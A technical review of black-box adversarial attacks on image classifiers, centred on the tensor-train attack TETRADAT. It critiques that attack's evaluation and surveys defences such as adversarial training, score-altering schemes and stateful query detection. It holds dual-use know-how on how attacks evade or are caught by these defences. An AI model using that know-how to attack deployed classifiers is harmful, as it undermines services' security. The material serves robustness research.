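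With a warm start, the earlier queries count towards these totals, so the attack reaches a quarter of the original amplitude after 8,000 queries. If it started afresh each time, it would need 500 + 2,000 + 8,000 = 10,500 queries, which exceeds the budget. PROTES won't follow this rule exactly, but the example suggests that a warm start saves about a quarter of the queries and that the attack can halve the amplitude only a few times on a difficult image.

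How much the tensor train has learned depends on when the attack succeeded. If one of the first hundred random candidates changes the label, the train has had at most one update, and the warm start is hardly different from a cold one. This does little harm on such an image, because a random pattern was enough to change its label.

### When the warm start might mislead

The opposite problem arises when the tensor train's distribution is too sharply peaked. A sharp peak is useful at the end of a search, but when the amplitude changes, the peak may be at a combination that no longer works.

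Suppose each of the 5,000 pixels has one option with a probability of 99.9%, and the pixels vary independently. A candidate then differs from the most probable combination in only five pixels on average. At 99.99%, about 61% of the candidates are identical to that combination, so most of the 100 queries in a round test the same image. An option with almost no probability rarely appears in a candidate, so PROTES is unlikely to detect that it has become useful.

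Because of nonlinear behaviour, what the search learned at one amplitude can also be wrong at another. At a large amplitude, the attack might succeed by bleaching an animal's fur until the texture disappears. At half that amplitude, the texture survives, and the best perturbation might instead add false edges, which would mean changing the choice for thousands of pixels. A warm start would bias the new search towards the bleaching pattern, while a random start would not.

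A compromise would be to keep the learned train but mix in some of the original randomness after each success, or to start afresh if several rounds bring no improvement. Starting afresh would require more queries, and only experiments on real classifiers could show how often the benefit justifies them.

Halving the amplitude can leave it almost twice as large as necessary. If an image needs an amplitude of at least 0.13 and the search succeeds at 0.25, the next attempt at 0.125 fails and the attack ends at 0.25. Trying a value halfway between the last success and the first failure would reduce the excess. The amplitude also has a lower limit of about 0.004, the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, which it reaches after six halvings from 0.25.

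### The amplitude of the final image

The printed algorithm has a discrepancy in its last line. After each success, it stores the combination of options and halves ε. The last line then builds the final image from the stored combination and the current ε, which is half the amplitude at which that combination worked.

Suppose the attack succeeds at 0.25, halves the amplitude to 0.125 and finds nothing more before the budget runs out. In the image that fooled the target model, the orange-brown pixel with lowered saturation was (0.8, 0.53, 0.4). Following the last line literally gives (0.8, 0.47, 0.3) instead, and weakens the change to every other altered pixel too. The target may well classify the resulting image correctly, since the search at that amplitude has just failed.

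This could be a slip in the pseudocode with no effect on the experiments. If the program saves the image that changed the label, or doubles ε before the last step, the result is correct. If it follows the printed line and doesn't query the target again, the measured distortion is smaller than the distortion that changed the label. We can't tell from the printed algorithm alone which amplitude the reported images have, because that depends on the released code. A reimplementation of TETRADAT can avoid the problem by storing the amplitude with the successful combination, or by keeping the image.

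## Measured success, distortion and comparisons

In December 2023, Chertkov and Oseledets reported testing TETRADAT on seven networks trained on ImageNet. They started with one image from each of the 1,000 classes. For each network, they kept only the images that both the target model and the surrogate, VGG-19, classified correctly, which left between 692 and 831 images per network. Each attack could use up to 10,000 queries per image. The baselines were One Pixel, Pixle and Square Attack.

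TETRADAT did well on success rate and poorly on the size of its changes.

| Comparison | Networks on which TETRADAT did better |
|---|---|
| Success rate, against all three baselines | 6 of 7 |
| L1 norm, against Pixle | 1 of 7 (MobileNet) |
| L2 norm, against Square Attack | 1 of 7 (GoogLeNet) |

With 700 to 800 images, a success rate near 90% has an uncertainty of about plus or minus two percentage points, so a narrow lead on one network is weak evidence. A lead on six networks is stronger evidence, but not as strong as six independent experiments, because the seven tests draw on the same 1,000 photographs.

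Image selection removed between 169 and 308 photographs per network, including any that VGG-19, TETRADAT's surrogate, misclassified. TETRADAT's success rate therefore applies only to images that its surrogate classifies correctly. The attribution map may mean little for the misclassified images, so including them could lower TETRADAT's success rate, but it would not lower those of the baselines, which don't use a surrogate.

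### Different limits for different attacks

Chertkov and Oseledets held Square Attack to an L∞ bound of 4/255, or about 0.016, but set no such bound on TETRADAT. This is the most serious problem with the comparison. Square Attack's designers tested it on ResNet-50 at a bound of 0.05, about three times as large, and it succeeded on practically all images within 10,000 queries. In the linear model, an attack with a third of the bound needs about ten times as many queries to lower the score by the same amount.

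The L2 norms show roughly how much more freedom TETRADAT had to change each value. Square moves nearly every value by the full 4/255, so its perturbation of a 224 × 224 image has an L2 norm of about 6.1. TETRADAT changes at most 5,000 pixels, or 15,000 values. To reach the same norm, its typical change has to be about 0.05, and its largest change at least that big. TETRADAT's average norm was higher than Square's on six networks, so its average amplitude there was probably more than three times Square's cap.

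The two success rates are therefore for different tasks. TETRADAT could make large changes to a tenth of the pixels, while Square could change every pixel but only slightly. Imposing the 4/255 cap on both would also be unfair, because an L∞ bound allows changes to every pixel and TETRADAT would still change only a tenth of them. An L2 bound suits both better. One could measure the L2 norm of each successful TETRADAT perturbation, run the L2 version of Square on the same image with that norm as its bound, and count how often it succeeds.

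One Pixel had a different handicap. Chertkov and Oseledets let it change 100 pixels instead of one, but that is still only 0.2% of the image, and TETRADAT could change fifty times as many. With 100 pixels, differential evolution also has to search over 500 numbers instead of five, using the same 10,000 queries. A low success rate for One Pixel in this test would therefore be weak evidence about TETRADAT's optimiser.

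*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that paints short coloured strokes on an image, and compares it with three patch attacks at "nominal" areas of 1% and 2%, but the limit is applied differently. The patch attacks have to respect it on each image. STROKE keeps adding strokes until the average coverage of the whole batch reaches the limit, and that average includes images on which the attack has already succeeded and stopped. The hardest images may therefore get several times the nominal area. For example, if 80% of the images stop at 0.2% coverage, the average reaches 1% only when the other 20% have 4.2% each, unless a separate limit on the number of strokes ends the phase first.

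### What the norms measure

The reported norms seem to be on an unusual scale. Software normally prepares an image for an ImageNet network by subtracting each colour's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which is 0.229 for red, 0.224 for green and 0.225 for blue. Dividing makes every change about 4.4 times larger. The table shows the effect on a perturbation that changes every value of a 224 × 224 image by 4/255.

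| Norm | Pixel values from 0 to 1 | Normalised values |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2,361 | about 10,450 |
| L2 | 6.1 | about 26.9 |

Square's norms in the TETRADAT experiment fit the right-hand column. This is an inference from arithmetic, and only the released code could confirm it. If it is right, readers need to divide the norms by about 4.4 to compare them with the bounds in other papers. It hardly affects the ranking of the attacks, because the three standard deviations differ by only about 2%.

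The choice between L1 and L2 matters more for the ranking. An attack that changes 10,000 values by 0.06 each has an L1 norm of 600 and an L2 norm of 6. An attack that moves 200 pixels to new places, changing 600 values by 0.4 each, has an L1 norm of 240 and an L2 norm of 9.8. The second attack therefore has the smaller distortion under L1 but the larger under L2. Pixle works like the second attack, so its lower L1 norm than TETRADAT on most networks is unsurprising.

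Square's advantage in L2 is more significant because Square isn't designed to reduce its perturbation. It stops when the label changes, with nearly every value still at the edge of the allowed range. TETRADAT uses the rest of its budget to shrink the perturbation, yet its norm was still larger on six networks. Suya and colleagues observe more generally that gradient-free attacks tend to do best under a fixed bound, while methods that estimate gradients are better at finding the smallest perturbation. TETRADAT is gradient-free but is designed to find the smallest perturbation.

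However, the averages are biased against TETRADAT, because Chertkov and Oseledets average the norms over successful attacks only, and each attack succeeds on a different set of images. Suppose 80 images are easy and 20 are hard. Attack A fools the network on all 100, with a norm of 4 on the easy images and 10 on the hard ones, so its average is 5.2. Attack B needs a norm of 5 on the easy images and fails on the hard ones, so its average is 5.0. B's average looks better, although A made the smaller change on every image where both attacks succeeded.

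TETRADAT usually had the highest success rate, so it resembles attack A. Its average L2 norm probably includes some difficult images on which Square failed, and may be lower on the images where both attacks succeeded. Square's average would hardly change on those shared images, since its L2 norm is nearly the same on every image. Comparing the two averages on only the shared images would show whether Square's is still lower.

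The discrepancy in the printed algorithm could bias TETRADAT's norms the other way. If the experiments also built the final images with half the amplitude that worked, the reported norms are too low, and TETRADAT compares even worse with Square than it appears to.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) avoids the problem of comparing attacks on different images, though for attacks that use gradients. The AttackBench framework it uses gives every attack the same query budget and pools the results of all attacks to find the best known perturbation. It then scores each attack by how close it comes to that perturbation. A version for score-based attacks could compare TETRADAT, Pixle and Square image by image, and failing on hard images wouldn't improve an attack's score.

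Besides norms, Chertkov and Oseledets reasonably cite visible artefacts as a reason to prefer TETRADAT. A change of 0.05 has the same norm in the texture of grass as in a clear sky, but most people would notice it only in the sky. Square's stripes and blocks have straight edges that can stand out even at a small amplitude, while TETRADAT never changes a pixel's hue. But a few example pictures aren't enough to show which attack people notice more, especially if TETRADAT's individual changes are three times as large. That would take a test with viewers, or at least a measure built to imitate human vision. Zarzecki and Arabas plan to add such a measure to their objective for the same reason.

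### Queries and computing time

The TETRADAT results don't include query counts. The total would be uninformative because the attack always uses its full budget unless someone stops it early, but the number of queries before the first misclassification would be easy to record. Without that number, readers can't tell whether TETRADAT typically succeeds after 200 queries or after 9,000. Square Attack and RIBA typically need about a hundred queries or fewer on undefended networks, at somewhat looser bounds.

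Gupta and colleagues count every failed attack as 10,000 queries, the full limit, so that an attack can't lower its average query count by failing. They also reran two competitors, IMPACT and Patch-RS, on the same images and hardware as their own attack. IMPACT evolves irregularly shaped patches, and Patch-RS uses random search to find a single patch. The target was ResNet-50, with a nominal patch area of 2%. The fourth column here is calculated from the second and third.

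| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries, with failures as 10,000 | Mean queries, successes only | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STROKE | 98.4% | 796 | about 646 | 0.22 |
| IMPACT | 95.8% | 839 | about 437 | 22.53 |
| Patch-RS | 92.4% | 1,557 | about 863 | 0.77 |

STROKE performs better under the first convention and IMPACT under the second. Both conventions are valid, but the first depends heavily on the limit (with a limit of 5,000, each failure would count for half as much), and the second favours attacks that fail on difficult images. Plotting the success rate against the number of queries avoids having to choose between them, and Gupta and colleagues also include such a plot.

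In their main comparison, Gupta and colleagues copied the baseline figures from the IMPACT paper. STROKE needed 24% fewer queries than IMPACT at this setting (796 against 1,044). In the matched reruns the gap shrank to 5%, so most of the apparent saving had come from differences between the two experiments rather than between the attacks.

IMPACT and STROKE use similar numbers of queries, but the last column shows that IMPACT takes about a hundred times as long. Because query counts don't capture this difference, Suya and colleagues want researchers to report local running time as well.

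TETRADAT's running time would be useful to know because the method does much more computation between queries than Square, which only draws a random square. Running time might not matter to an attacker whose target is slow or expensive to query, but it would matter to someone checking the robustness of their own model on thousands of images.

### The advantage of a surrogate

TETRADAT used gradients from VGG-19, while the three attacks compared with it used only the target model's scores. Suya and colleagues argue that a comparison should give every attack the same information, and show how much a difference in information can change the results.

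Suya and colleagues use the example of ODS-RGF, an attack that uses gradients from surrogate models to choose its search directions. Its designers had shown that it needed fewer queries than Square Attack, which uses no surrogate. Suya and colleagues gave Square the same four surrogates in the simplest way they could think of. They first made adversarial images on the surrogates and sent these to the target, then ran ordinary Square only on the images for which this failed to fool the target.

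| Attack | Surrogates | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | none | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | four | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Transfer first, then Square | four | 100% | 117 |

If the images that failed to transfer needed at least as many queries as an average image, then at most about 5% of the images failed to transfer. Attacks built on the surrogates had already succeeded on the rest before the search began.

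The same baseline would be easy to build for TETRADAT. The attacker already has VGG-19 and has computed gradients on it, so they could try a perturbation made on VGG-19 against the target, then run Square on the images the target still classifies correctly. One surrogate would help less than four, and transfer is harder under a bound of 4/255 than under a loose one. Still, TETRADAT should have to beat this attack before anyone credits its use of the surrogate. GFCS is another natural comparison, since it also works with a single surrogate and was available more than a year before TETRADAT.

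### Easy targets

When several attacks succeed on nearly every image, their success rates are too similar to rank them. Suya and colleagues recommend harder settings, such as targeted attacks and networks trained to resist attacks, and point out that a stronger attack would also matter most there.

The ranking of two attacks can reverse between untargeted and targeted tests. On ResNet-50, with a nominal area of 2% and 10,000 queries, STROKE succeeded on 98.4% of images in untargeted attacks, compared with a published figure of 96.4% for IMPACT. In targeted attacks, which had to produce a randomly chosen wrong class, STROKE succeeded on 43.0% and IMPACT on 57.8%. TETRADAT has only an untargeted version, so its success rate on the harder targeted task is unknown.

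Chertkov and Oseledets included two networks that they call adversarially trained, meaning that their training data included adversarial images. This training seems to have been a weak defence, since Square succeeded on 79% to 93% of the images even at 4/255.

In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) got a very different result for the same attack and bound. They tested 13 black-box attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images, using models from RobustBench, a public ranking of defended networks. Square succeeded on about 16% of images for an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and on about 9% for the largest defended models. (They also report 79% for Square, but assign it to two different settings, so it's unclear how much the training lowered the rate.) They complain that researchers still tend to test new black-box attacks with large perturbation bounds, small networks and undefended targets.

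The defended ResNet-50 would make a good test for TETRADAT, because a better optimiser could improve substantially on Square's result. AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks with access to the model's gradients, succeeded on about 44% of images, so Square missed a successful perturbation within the bound for at least 28% of all images. On an undefended network where Square already succeeds on 98%, a better optimiser could gain at most two percentage points.

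### Three missing experiments

TETRADAT combines an attribution map, a set of colour changes, a tensor-train distribution and a shrinking amplitude, and its success rate reflects all four together. Finding out which parts matter requires ablations, which change one part and leave the rest alone. Three ablations would be particularly useful.

| Change to TETRADAT | Part under test |
|---|---|
| TT-rank 1 instead of 5 | the modelled dependence between pixels |
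| 5,000 random pixels instead of the highest-ranked ones | the attribution map |
| random search on the same pixels and options | PROTES |

If the attack works as well at rank 1 as at rank 5, the tensor train contributes nothing beyond a separate set of probabilities for each pixel, and the attack's success would be hard to credit to tensor trains. If rank 5 is clearly better, the search has learned something useful about combinations of pixels from only about 1,000 selected candidates. The same learning rate can move a rank-1 and a rank-5 distribution by different amounts, so a fair comparison would tune it for each rank.

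A random choice of 5,000 pixels shares only about 500 with the attribution map's choice. If random pixels work as well as the map's, VGG-19 is unnecessary and TETRADAT becomes a purely score-based attack, which would make the comparison with Square fairer.

If the random pixels do worse, the attributions still may not be the reason. Pixels with high attributions tend to lie together on the object, while random ones are scattered over the image, and Square's ablations showed that grouped changes need far fewer queries than scattered ones. A block of 71 × 71 pixels in the middle of the image would be a useful control, because it groups almost exactly 5,000 pixels together and the object in an ImageNet photograph is usually near the centre. Another control is the attribution map of a VGG-19 with random weights. If the pixels chosen from that map work equally well, the attack depends on the outlines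 in the photograph and not on anything the surrogate has learned.

**Random search** uses the same 5,000 pixels, three options and halving of the amplitude, but no distribution. It changes the options of a few pixels at random, queries the target, and keeps the change if the score falls. It is about the simplest optimiser there is, so it is a natural baseline for new ones.

Patch-RS suggests that such a baseline can be strong. In the matched runs, it used random search to fool ResNet-50 on 92.4% of images with a patch of only about 1,000 pixels, although it could give those pixels any colour.

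A related check, which needs no new attack, is to count separately the images on which the attack succeeds within the first 100 candidates. Those candidates come from a tensor train that hasn't learned anything yet, so every success among them is due to chance and a large amplitude. The count would show how many images are left for PROTES to solve.

Zarzecki and Arabas have already built most of what such a test needs, and they offer their framework for testing other methods. None of their seven optimisers uses tensor trains. Their perturbations are continuous, so adding PROTES would require a fixed list of options for each pixel value, and the other optimisers would have to use the same list.

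The existing sample is large enough for these experiments. If two versions of TETRADAT are run on the same 750 images and their outcomes differ on 5% of them (about 37), chance alone would rarely make their numbers of successful attacks differ by more than 12, or 1.6 percentage points. However, both versions might succeed on nearly every image, so a tighter limit on the perturbation would be more useful than extra images.

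An ablation also has to keep the number of queries equal. Gupta and colleagues removed the second phase of STROKE, in which the attack replaces strokes already painted. At a nominal area of 1%, the success rate fell from 84.6% to 64.0%. But the shortened attack stopped after painting its last stroke, while the full one could use up to 10,000 queries. Part of the difference may come from the extra queries. Restarting the shortened attack with new strokes until it reached the same query limit would separate the effect of the second phase from that of the extra queries.

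### Later tests and benchmarks

No one seems to have published an independent test of TETRADAT, and no other tensor-train attack on image classifiers seems to have followed it. The most similar attack is TenAd, by Haghjooei and Rezghi, but it uses outer products instead of tensor trains, targets video classifiers, and relies only on the classifier's labels, not its scores. Its results therefore can't confirm or refute those Chertkov and Oseledets reported for TETRADAT.

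Recent benchmarks don't fill the gap either. AttackBench covers gradient-based attacks. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) sets common conditions for transfer attacks, which never use the target's outputs to improve a perturbation. BlackboxBench is a better fit, and Djilani and colleagues describe it as the most complete benchmark of black-box attacks. It implements 29 query-based and 30 transfer-based methods and tests them on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, in targeted and untargeted settings, under L2 and L∞ bounds. Its untargeted L2 setting would put TETRADAT and Square under the same limit, which the original experiment did not do.

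## Defences against query-based search

A defender can retrain the network so that small changes to an image have less effect, return scores that mislead the search, or watch for the long runs of near-identical images that a search produces. Retraining reduces accuracy, misleading scores are less reliable for all users, and monitoring causes false alarms.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer perturbs each training image within a chosen bound to raise the network's loss, then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the perturbed image correctly. In the linear model, this favours smaller slopes. If training halves every slope, an attack that averages random directions needs four times as many queries to lower the score by the same amount. Adversarial training also leaves some images with no successful perturbation within the bound.

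RobustBench ranks defended networks by robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly under AutoAttack. On ImageNet the L∞ bound is 4/255. The ranks below are from the time of the RobustBlack tests by Djilani and colleagues. The last two columns give the success rates of two attacks.

| Network | Rank | Robust accuracy | AutoAttack | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 25.3% | 50.5% | 20.6% |
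| ResNet-50 | 18 | 35.0% | 43.8% | 16.1% |
| WideResNet-50 | 17 | 38.1% | 42.9% | 15.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 7 | 55.8% | 28.0% | 8.9% |
| Swin-L | 1 | 59.6% | 26.0% | 8.7% |

The three ResNets had adversarial training alone, while the other two models also had heavy data augmentation and extensive pretraining. The effect of adversarial training alone was clearest against TREMBA, an attack that searches a compressed code learned from surrogate models. TREMBA fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 89.6% of images and an adversarially trained one on 3.6%.

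A high rank doesn't guarantee resistance to black-box attacks. The second-ranked network combines a defended model with an ordinary one, and several transfer attacks did better against it than against networks with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect this is because the ordinary model resembles the attackers' surrogates. Using a defended surrogate instead raised one transfer attack's success rate on Swin-L from 0.5% to 8.2%, so an ordinary VGG-19 may be a poor surrogate for attacking a defended target.

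The defence lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Robust accuracy counts all test images, while the success rates seem to count only those the network originally classified correctly. If so, the two measures together imply that the defended ResNet-50 classifies about 62% of unaltered images correctly, compared with about 76% for an ordinary one. By the same calculation, Swin-L reaches about 80%, but it has nearly eight times as many parameters.

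The two adversarially trained Inception networks in the TETRADAT experiment are weak evidence about networks like the defended ResNet-50. At the same perturbation bound, Square succeeded five to six times as often on the Inception networks as on the ResNet-50. Chertkov and Oseledets link to the Inception networks but don't describe their training. Early adversarial training often used perturbations from a single gradient step. A network can learn to resist these perturbations by distorting its gradients, yet remain vulnerable to a search that doesn't use gradients. Square's high success rates would fit this explanation.

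TETRADAT's amplitudes were probably more than three times 4/255, and training against small changes gives little assurance of robustness to larger ones. When Djilani and colleagues raised the bound to 16/255 and doubled the budget of the query-only attacks, the gap between the defended and undefended ResNet-50 narrowed. Even on a top-ranked network, a high success rate for TETRADAT would mean little unless the attack stayed within the bound used for the ranking.

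### Random noise and reversed scores

A defence that needs less computation leaves the network unchanged and makes its answers less useful to an attacker. In 2021, Zeyu Qin and colleagues proposed adding random noise to every image before classifying it. Suppose a change to the image lowers the margin by 0.01, but the noise shifts each reading by about 0.05. An attacker who compares one reading before the change with one after it will correctly see that the margin fell only about 56% of the time.

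Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), from 2022, changes the scores after classification but keeps the label. Its linear version divides the margin between the top two logits into intervals of length 6 and reverses the order within each interval. For example, true margins of 2 and 4 appear as 4 and 2. An attack that tries to lower the displayed margin therefore raises the true one.

This defence is weak against an attacker that also reverses direction. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) tested this in *Dashed Line Defense* with a version of Square that switches between lowering and raising the displayed margin whenever it stops making progress. Their own defence, DLD, divides each interval into narrow strips. The displayed margin rises with the true margin in every other strip and falls as the true margin rises in the others.

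With their settings, a true margin of 4 appears as 0.6, and every smaller positive margin appears as more than 0.6. An attack that has accepted a candidate with a true margin of 4 therefore rejects all further improvements until a single step changes the label. Raising the displayed margin instead creates similar traps.

The table shows how many of 1,000 ImageNet images a WideResNet-50 still classified correctly after attacks with an L∞ bound of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. The last column gives the lowest accuracy under four versions of Square.

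| Defence | No attack | Standard Square | Most damaging version |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| weaker image noise | 97.4% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| stronger image noise | 95.8% | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| AAA, linear | 100% | 73.4% | 22.2% |
| AAA, wave-shaped | 100% | 52.4% | 36.8% |
| DLD | 100% | 72.3% | 60.9% |

DLD has the best result in the last column, but the short query budget makes it look more effective than it is. The most damaging version of the attack against DLD is slow because it sometimes accepts worse candidates. Even with no defence, it left 58.1% of images correctly classified, and DLD raised that figure by less than three percentage points. With 10,000 queries, this version might cause many more misclassifications.

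DLD never changes a label, but it makes the scores less reliable. With two classes, for example, a logit margin of 4 means 98% confidence, but a displayed margin of 0.6 means only 65%.

### Gradient confusion

A defender can also use the network's own gradients to decide how to mislead the attacker. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, do this for every query:

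1. Classify the image and calculate how its logits respond to changes in the pixels.
2. Find how the displayed margin would have to depend on the logits for its gradient to point as far as possible from the true one.
3. Search for probabilities that come close to this and stay near the original ones. On ImageNet, the search adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 scores.
4. If the top class has changed, restore it.

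The method was compared with earlier defences on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using a ResNet-18 and an L∞ version of the Square attack limited to 1,000 queries. Random logit scaling multiplies all the logits by a new random factor at each query.

| Defence | Success rate of Square | Mean queries per success | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 99.4% | 112 | – |
| noise on the image | 80.5% | 179 | 1% |
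| noise on the logits | 64.1% | 114 | 0.6% |
| random logit scaling | 47.3% | 91 | 0% |
| AAA, wave-shaped | 43.4% | 82 | 0.1% |
| gradient confusion | 30.7% | 11 | 0% |

The mean of 11 queries suggests that most of the remaining successes came from Square's opening stripes or first few squares, and that further search added almost nothing. Gradient confusion was less effective on the transformer ViT-B/16, where Square still succeeded on 33.8% of images, with a mean of 257 queries. AAA worked better on this model, limiting Square's success rate to 26.7%.

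Javeri and colleagues attribute the protection to the misleading gradient, but the deviation they measured is too small to account for all of it. Over 100 steps of Square on ten CIFAR-10 images, the displayed gradient was on average only 25 to 28 degrees from the true one. A small step 28 degrees off still makes 88% of the progress of a step along the true gradient. The defence solves a new optimisation problem for each query, so the displayed scores may also jump between neighbouring images and trap Square, as happens with DLD.

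The method was also tested against two attacks designed to overcome altered scores. One averages repeated answers, and the other reverses direction when progress stalls. On ViT-B/16, the better of the two succeeded on 40.5% of images against AAA, 36.2% against random logit scaling and 30.1% against gradient confusion. But ordinary Square, which these attacks were meant to improve on, had already reached 33.8% against gradient confusion. If the settings were the same, the worst case for gradient confusion is 33.8%, and its lead over random logit scaling is at most 2.4 points on 1,000 images, which could be due to chance.

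Gradient confusion preserves every label but changes the probabilities more than the other defences do. On ImageNet, the absolute changes added up to 0.58 on average, equivalent to moving 29 percentage points of probability between classes. This exceeded the intended limit of 0.5, possibly because of the final rescaling or the label correction.

Javeri and colleagues put the extra running time at about 15%. This looks low, because calculating even one gradient usually takes at least as long as classifying the image.

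Defences that alter only the classifier's scores can't stop attacks that rely only on the predicted label. At best they force an attacker to use a label-only attack, which usually takes more queries. A service whose users don't need scores could get the same protection by returning only the label.

### How altered scores would affect PROTES

No one seems to have tested PROTES or TETRADAT against any of these defences, so the defences' effect can only be inferred from how the optimiser works. Batsheva and colleagues designed PROTES to use only the ranking of scores within each batch, so a defence that replaced every score with its square root would not change which candidates PROTES selects.

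With more than two classes, multiplying the logits by a constant can change which candidate has the lowest probability for the true class, because each probability depends on all the logits. Random logit scaling would reorder many more candidates than a fixed constant does, because it changes the constant from one query to the next.

Noise also changes the order of the candidates' scores. If the true scores in a batch have standard deviation s, the noise has standard deviation n, and both are roughly Gaussian, the search needs about 1 + n²/s² times as many candidates to learn equally well which ones to favour. When n equals s, it needs about twice as many queries.

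The problem would grow during a TETRADAT attack, because halving the amplitude roughly halves the spread of the scores while the noise stays the same. A factor of 2 at the first amplitude becomes 5 at the second and 17 at the third. Noise on the image can also change a label by chance. TETRADAT would count this as a success and halve the amplitude too early.

PROTES might handle noise better than Square in one respect. If Square keeps the lowest reading so far, a reading that is low only because of noise can block better candidates for a long time. PROTES uses such a reading in only one update, but TETRADAT's updates are unusually strong, so even one could do lasting damage.

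Reversed scores would probably harm PROTES more than noise would. If all the margins in a batch fall within one interval of linear AAA, the displayed order is the reverse of the true order, and PROTES selects the ten worst candidates. With DLD, about half the candidates fall in strips where the order is reversed, and these get the lowest displayed margins. PROTES would then select, from that half, the candidates with the largest true margins.

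Square gets stuck in this situation, but PROTES would learn to sample perturbations that favour the true class. TETRADAT minimises the true-class score instead of the margin, but the effect should be similar because these defences move the two together. A large amplitude might help the attack by spreading the batch over several intervals, because candidates in a lower interval still rank ahead of those in a higher one.

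The effect of gradient confusion on PROTES is harder to predict, because Javeri and colleagues designed it to mislead attacks that take small steps from one image to the next. PROTES compares candidates that can differ in thousands of pixels.

### Query detection

A service can also ignore the scores and look for attacks in the sequence of submitted images. Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner introduced this approach in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). A single malicious image is hard to recognise, but an attacker usually submits many images that closely resemble earlier ones.

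*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes the usual design of a stateful defence. A detector reduces each image to a short list of features, compares the list with those of earlier queries, and raises an alarm if the distance between them is below a threshold.

The detector by Chen and colleagues raises an alarm when it finds a group of similar queries. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) explains that the detector can raise at most one alarm for every k + 1 queries, where k is a setting, and that the service blocks the account after an alarm. If k were 50, an attack with 10,000 similar queries could trigger up to 196 alarms, and the attacker would need a new account after each one.

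Blacklight, a detector from 2022, reduced the success rate of some leading black-box attacks to 0%. However, *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports attacks that Blacklight failed to stop, so the earlier result does not guarantee protection against attackers who know about the detector.

Detecting attacks by the similarity between queries can cause false alarms. The same paper gives the example of stills from a security camera, which resemble each other although no one is attacking. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes false alarms to comparing each new image with one earlier image at a time, because harmless images can be unexpectedly similar. It proposes examining how whole sequences of queries relate to each other. A stricter threshold would also reduce false alarms, but it would miss more attacks. Even if only one harmless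 image in a thousand triggered an alarm, a service with a million images a day would have to deal with a thousand false alarms daily.

Detection has little effect on a pure transfer attack, which may need only one query, but adversarial training helps. Adversarial training reduced the success rate of LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks in the RobustBlack tests, from 87.4% to 2.2%.

TETRADAT, by contrast, should be easy to detect, although this too is reasoning, not a test result. All its candidates are copies of one photograph with at most 5,000 of the 50,176 pixels changed. At the start, two random candidates choose the same option for about a third of the 5,000 selected pixels, so they differ in at most about 3,300 pixels, or 7% of the image. They become more alike as the search distribution narrows and the amplitude shrinks. A detector that treats such images as similar could raise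 an alarm during the first batch of 100, before PROTES first updates its tensor train.
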